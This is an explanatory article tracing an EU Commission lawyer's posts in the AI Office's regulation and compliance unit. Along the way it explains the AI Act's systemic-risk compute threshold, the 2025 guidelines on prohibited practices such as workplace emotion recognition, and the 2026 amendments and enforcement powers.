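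The AI Office is part of the European Commission's DG CNECT, not a separate agency. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, almost four months before the Council adopted the Act. On 29 May the Commission announced how it would organise the Office and put Lucilla Sioli in charge. She had already been running the DG CNECT directorate responsible for AI.

Ivanova's unit became part of the Office under a new name. Kilian Gross has headed the unit, A2 "Artificial Intelligence – Regulation and Compliance", since 16 June 2024, according to *Kilian Gross*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The unit had earlier prepared the proposal for the Act and followed the negotiations. Ivanova's 2024 biographies place her in A2 under its old name, AI Policy Development and Coordination, so she probably stayed in the unit when its name and tasks changed.

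The EU's official directory of 16 November 2025 lists the AI Office as Directorate A, with six units (European Commission, 2025). The unit's old name can mislead anyone who looks Ivanova up, because "Policy Coordination" now belongs to A4, which has a different head. A2 is the unit for regulation and compliance, still under Gross. RegHorizon's undated profile, *Kilian Gross*, also lists him as deputy director of the Office. The directory doesn't give him that title, so the profile is probably later.

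The unit's main task is to ensure that people apply and comply with the Act. It drafts guidance, supports codes of practice and technical standards, and works with other countries on AI regulation. It also prepares implementing acts, which set uniform procedures, and delegated acts, which let the Commission change certain details of the law. In slides from June 2025, Wahal (2025), a legal officer in the unit, announced a public consultation on how to classify high-risk systems and a service desk where companies could ask about the Act.

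National authorities supervise most AI systems, including most high-risk ones, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A lawyer in A2 may therefore spend more time interpreting the rules than working on cases against particular companies.

### Head of sector, and the other titles

The best evidence for Ivanova's later post comes from her employer, the European Commission. Its *Al patrulea webinar privind Pactul IA*, the Romanian version of the programme for a webinar on 3 April 2025, lists her as head of the sector for legal oversight of the AI Act's implementation. The Latvian version, *Ceturtais MI pakta tīmekļseminārs par Pamatnostādnēm par aizliegtu MI praksi*, dated two days after the event, gives the same post.

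Both are machine translations of one English page, so they count as a single source. She almost certainly held the post, but its English name could be "legal supervision" instead of "legal oversight". Under either name, her sector might check how the member states apply the Act, or check the Commission's own guidance and legal acts, or do both. The programme lists Irina Orssich, in the same unit, as head of the sector for governance and regulatory policy, which suggests that Ivanova's team deals more with interpreting the law than with organising the authorities that apply it.

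Other profiles give different titles, mostly because they are older.

| Source | Date | Post | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Undated | Legal and policy officer | Uses the unit's old name |
| OpenForum Europe | 2024 | Legal and policy officer | Uses the unit's old name |
| European Internet Forum | Undated | Legal and policy officer, AI Office | New heading above a text from the time of the negotiations |
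| CPDP, 2024 biography | 2024 | Legal and policy officer | Someone updated the text after the Act's adoption |
| European Commission | March and April 2025 | Head of sector | Her employer's own programme |
| CPDP, other profile | Undated | Senior policy expert | Conflicts with the rest on her specialism and country |

The 2024 CPDP biography is the most useful older biography for dating Ivanova's promotion to head of sector. Its author had updated it to mention the adoption of the Act and would presumably have corrected her title at the same time. If so, she was promoted between about May 2024 and the end of March 2025. The June 2024 reorganisation would have been an obvious time, but there is no direct evidence for it.

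The other CPDP profile describes her as a telecoms specialist in Italy, which is harder to explain by the profile's age. It mentions neither her unit nor the AI Act. The Commission has a research site at Ispra in Italy, but the directory gives a Belgian telephone number for the head of A2. Because the profile is undated and has no verifiable detail, it is weak evidence against a dated programme from the Commission.

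Her post is last documented in April 2025. The November 2025 directory names nobody below head of unit in the AI Office's units, so her absence from it does not mean she had left. No known source from 2026 gives her post, so it is uncertain whether she still held it then.

### The panel on systemic risk, May 2024

Before her new title appeared, Ivanova was due to speak on the panel "FLOPs and beyond: Decoding the AI Act's Systemic Risk Criteria" at CPDP's 2024 conference. The conference used the panel's venue on 22 and 23 May (CPDP, 2024), so the panel met within two days of the Council adopting the Act on 21 May. Microsoft organised the panel. It develops AI models and sells access to them, so it had an interest in how the Commission would interpret the criteria.

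The criteria determine which general-purpose models count as having "systemic risk". Providers of those models have extra duties. They must test the models, including by trying to make them fail, and assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through society. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Pinsent Masons explains that, under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on numbers. This figure is the total for the whole training process, not a measure of the computer's speed.

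A common estimate of that total for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 10 trillion tokens (10^13), the estimate is 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the same model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.

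The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can't wait until the model is finished, because developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance and should know what the total will be. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks, despite the amount of computation.

This advance knowledge is the main advantage of counting operations, since nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. The disadvantage is that the amount of computation used to train a model is a weak indicator of its abilities. Better data or training methods could make a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations more capable than an older one trained with 2 × 10^25. As developers use more computation each year, a fixed threshold also covers more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier.

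The Act lets the Commission correct for this, which is presumably what "beyond" in the panel's title refers to. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It considers factors such as the model's size, the quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. It can also change the threshold by delegated act. The Commission's Joint Research Centre later published a report on the subject, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

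No known account of the panel attributes a remark to Ivanova. But her presence on the programme suggests that her work in 2024 extended to general-purpose models, which were not in the proposal she helped draft.

### The webinar of April 2025

The webinar was about which software the Act covers and which uses it bans, an earlier and more basic part of the law's application. It was the fourth in a series for the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which companies and other organisations prepare for the Act. The European Commission's *AI Pact Events* gives the English title as "Guidelines for Prohibited AI Practices and the definition of an AI system". Ivanova spoke alongside Orssich and Tatjana Evas, and Arnaud Latil, a law professor at the Sorbonne, moderated.

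The Commission had consulted the public on both subjects from 13 November to 11 December 2024. It published the guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, according to Lexology's *Navigating the Future of AI* (2025). The bans had taken effect on 2 February, so companies had to comply for two days before they could read how the Commission interpreted them. The guidelines on the definition followed on 6 February, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems*. The webinar programme dates the guidelines on prohibited practices to 2 February, probably a confusion with the start of the bans.

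Any analysis starts with the definition of an AI system, because the bans in Article 5 cover only AI systems. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Recent AI Act Guidance* explains that the guidelines go through the elements of the definition in Article 3(1), including autonomy, adaptiveness and objectives. In practice the most important element is often inference, which means that the system works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. A program that only carries out rules written entirely by people does not do this.

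Emotion recognition in the workplace shows how the two sets of guidelines work together. A call centre might buy software that estimates how angry each speaker is on a telephone call. The developer trained it on thousands of recordings that people had labelled as calm or angry, so the software infers its results and is an AI system. An alarm that goes off above a fixed volume would probably not be one, even if the call centre used it for the same purpose.

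Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether the call centre may use the software depends on whose voice it analyses:

- **Customers.** The guidelines do not treat this as prohibited, because the customers aren't at work in the call centre. The system is still high-risk, and the company must tell customers about it.
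- **Employees.** The ban applies if the company uses the software to monitor their anger. A general wish to reduce stress or improve service is not a medical or safety reason.
- **Employees in training.** The guidelines accept this if the results do not go to the personnel department and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion.

Since customers and employees speak on the same line, a company that wants to analyse only the customers has to separate the two voices and avoid tracking its staff. It could avoid the ban by analysing a written transcript, because the guidelines apply the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. This is a little odd, since an employer could learn much the same about an employee's mood from her words as from her tone, but only analysing her tone would fall under Article 5.

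The training exception is the most doubtful part of this reading. Article 5 mentions only medical and safety reasons, and an employee may not feel free to refuse training that her employer offers. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice could decide that the exception has no basis in the text. A cautious company would not rely on it without good safeguards.

At the time of the webinar, companies already had to obey the bans, but the Act's rules on fines did not apply until 2 August 2025. Since then, a company using a prohibited system has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The webinar's agenda included enforcement and case studies.

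The Commission put the recording and slides online, but its event page does not show which topics each of the three speakers covered or what they said. Evas may have covered the definition, as she did at the European Law Institute's event, and Ivanova the prohibitions, but this is a guess based on their other work. Unit A2 prepares the Commission's guidance on the Act, so the guidelines probably came from there, but they are the Commission's interpretation and no source names Ivanova as their author.

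### New rules and powers in 2026

The law Ivanova's sector oversaw changed before much of it had taken effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to make it easier to apply. Most rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, but the technical standards companies needed were late. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page of its online guide to the Act, is based on the consolidated text of 27 July, which already includes the changes. These postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028.

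The amendment closest to Ivanova's research on discrimination concerns the exception for using sensitive data to test for bias. The Commission proposed to extend it, with safeguards, to all AI systems and models, and to deployers as well as providers. The extension to deployers would matter most to the employer in the earlier recruitment example, who could then check whether the software disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnic origin without relying on the vendor to do so.

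The Commission also proposed moving more supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, including supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The AI Office could then examine both the model and the product, instead of leaving the product to a national authority that may know little about the model.

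The Office gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked about the AI Office's technical capacity after revelations about Mythos, an AI model from the US company Anthropic. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

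Technical staff can establish what a model does, but a fine also requires a legal case that will hold up in court. Unit A2 would be a natural place to prepare that case, and Ivanova's sector could be involved if it still has the same tasks. No known source connects her personally with the 2026 amendments or with any action against a model provider.
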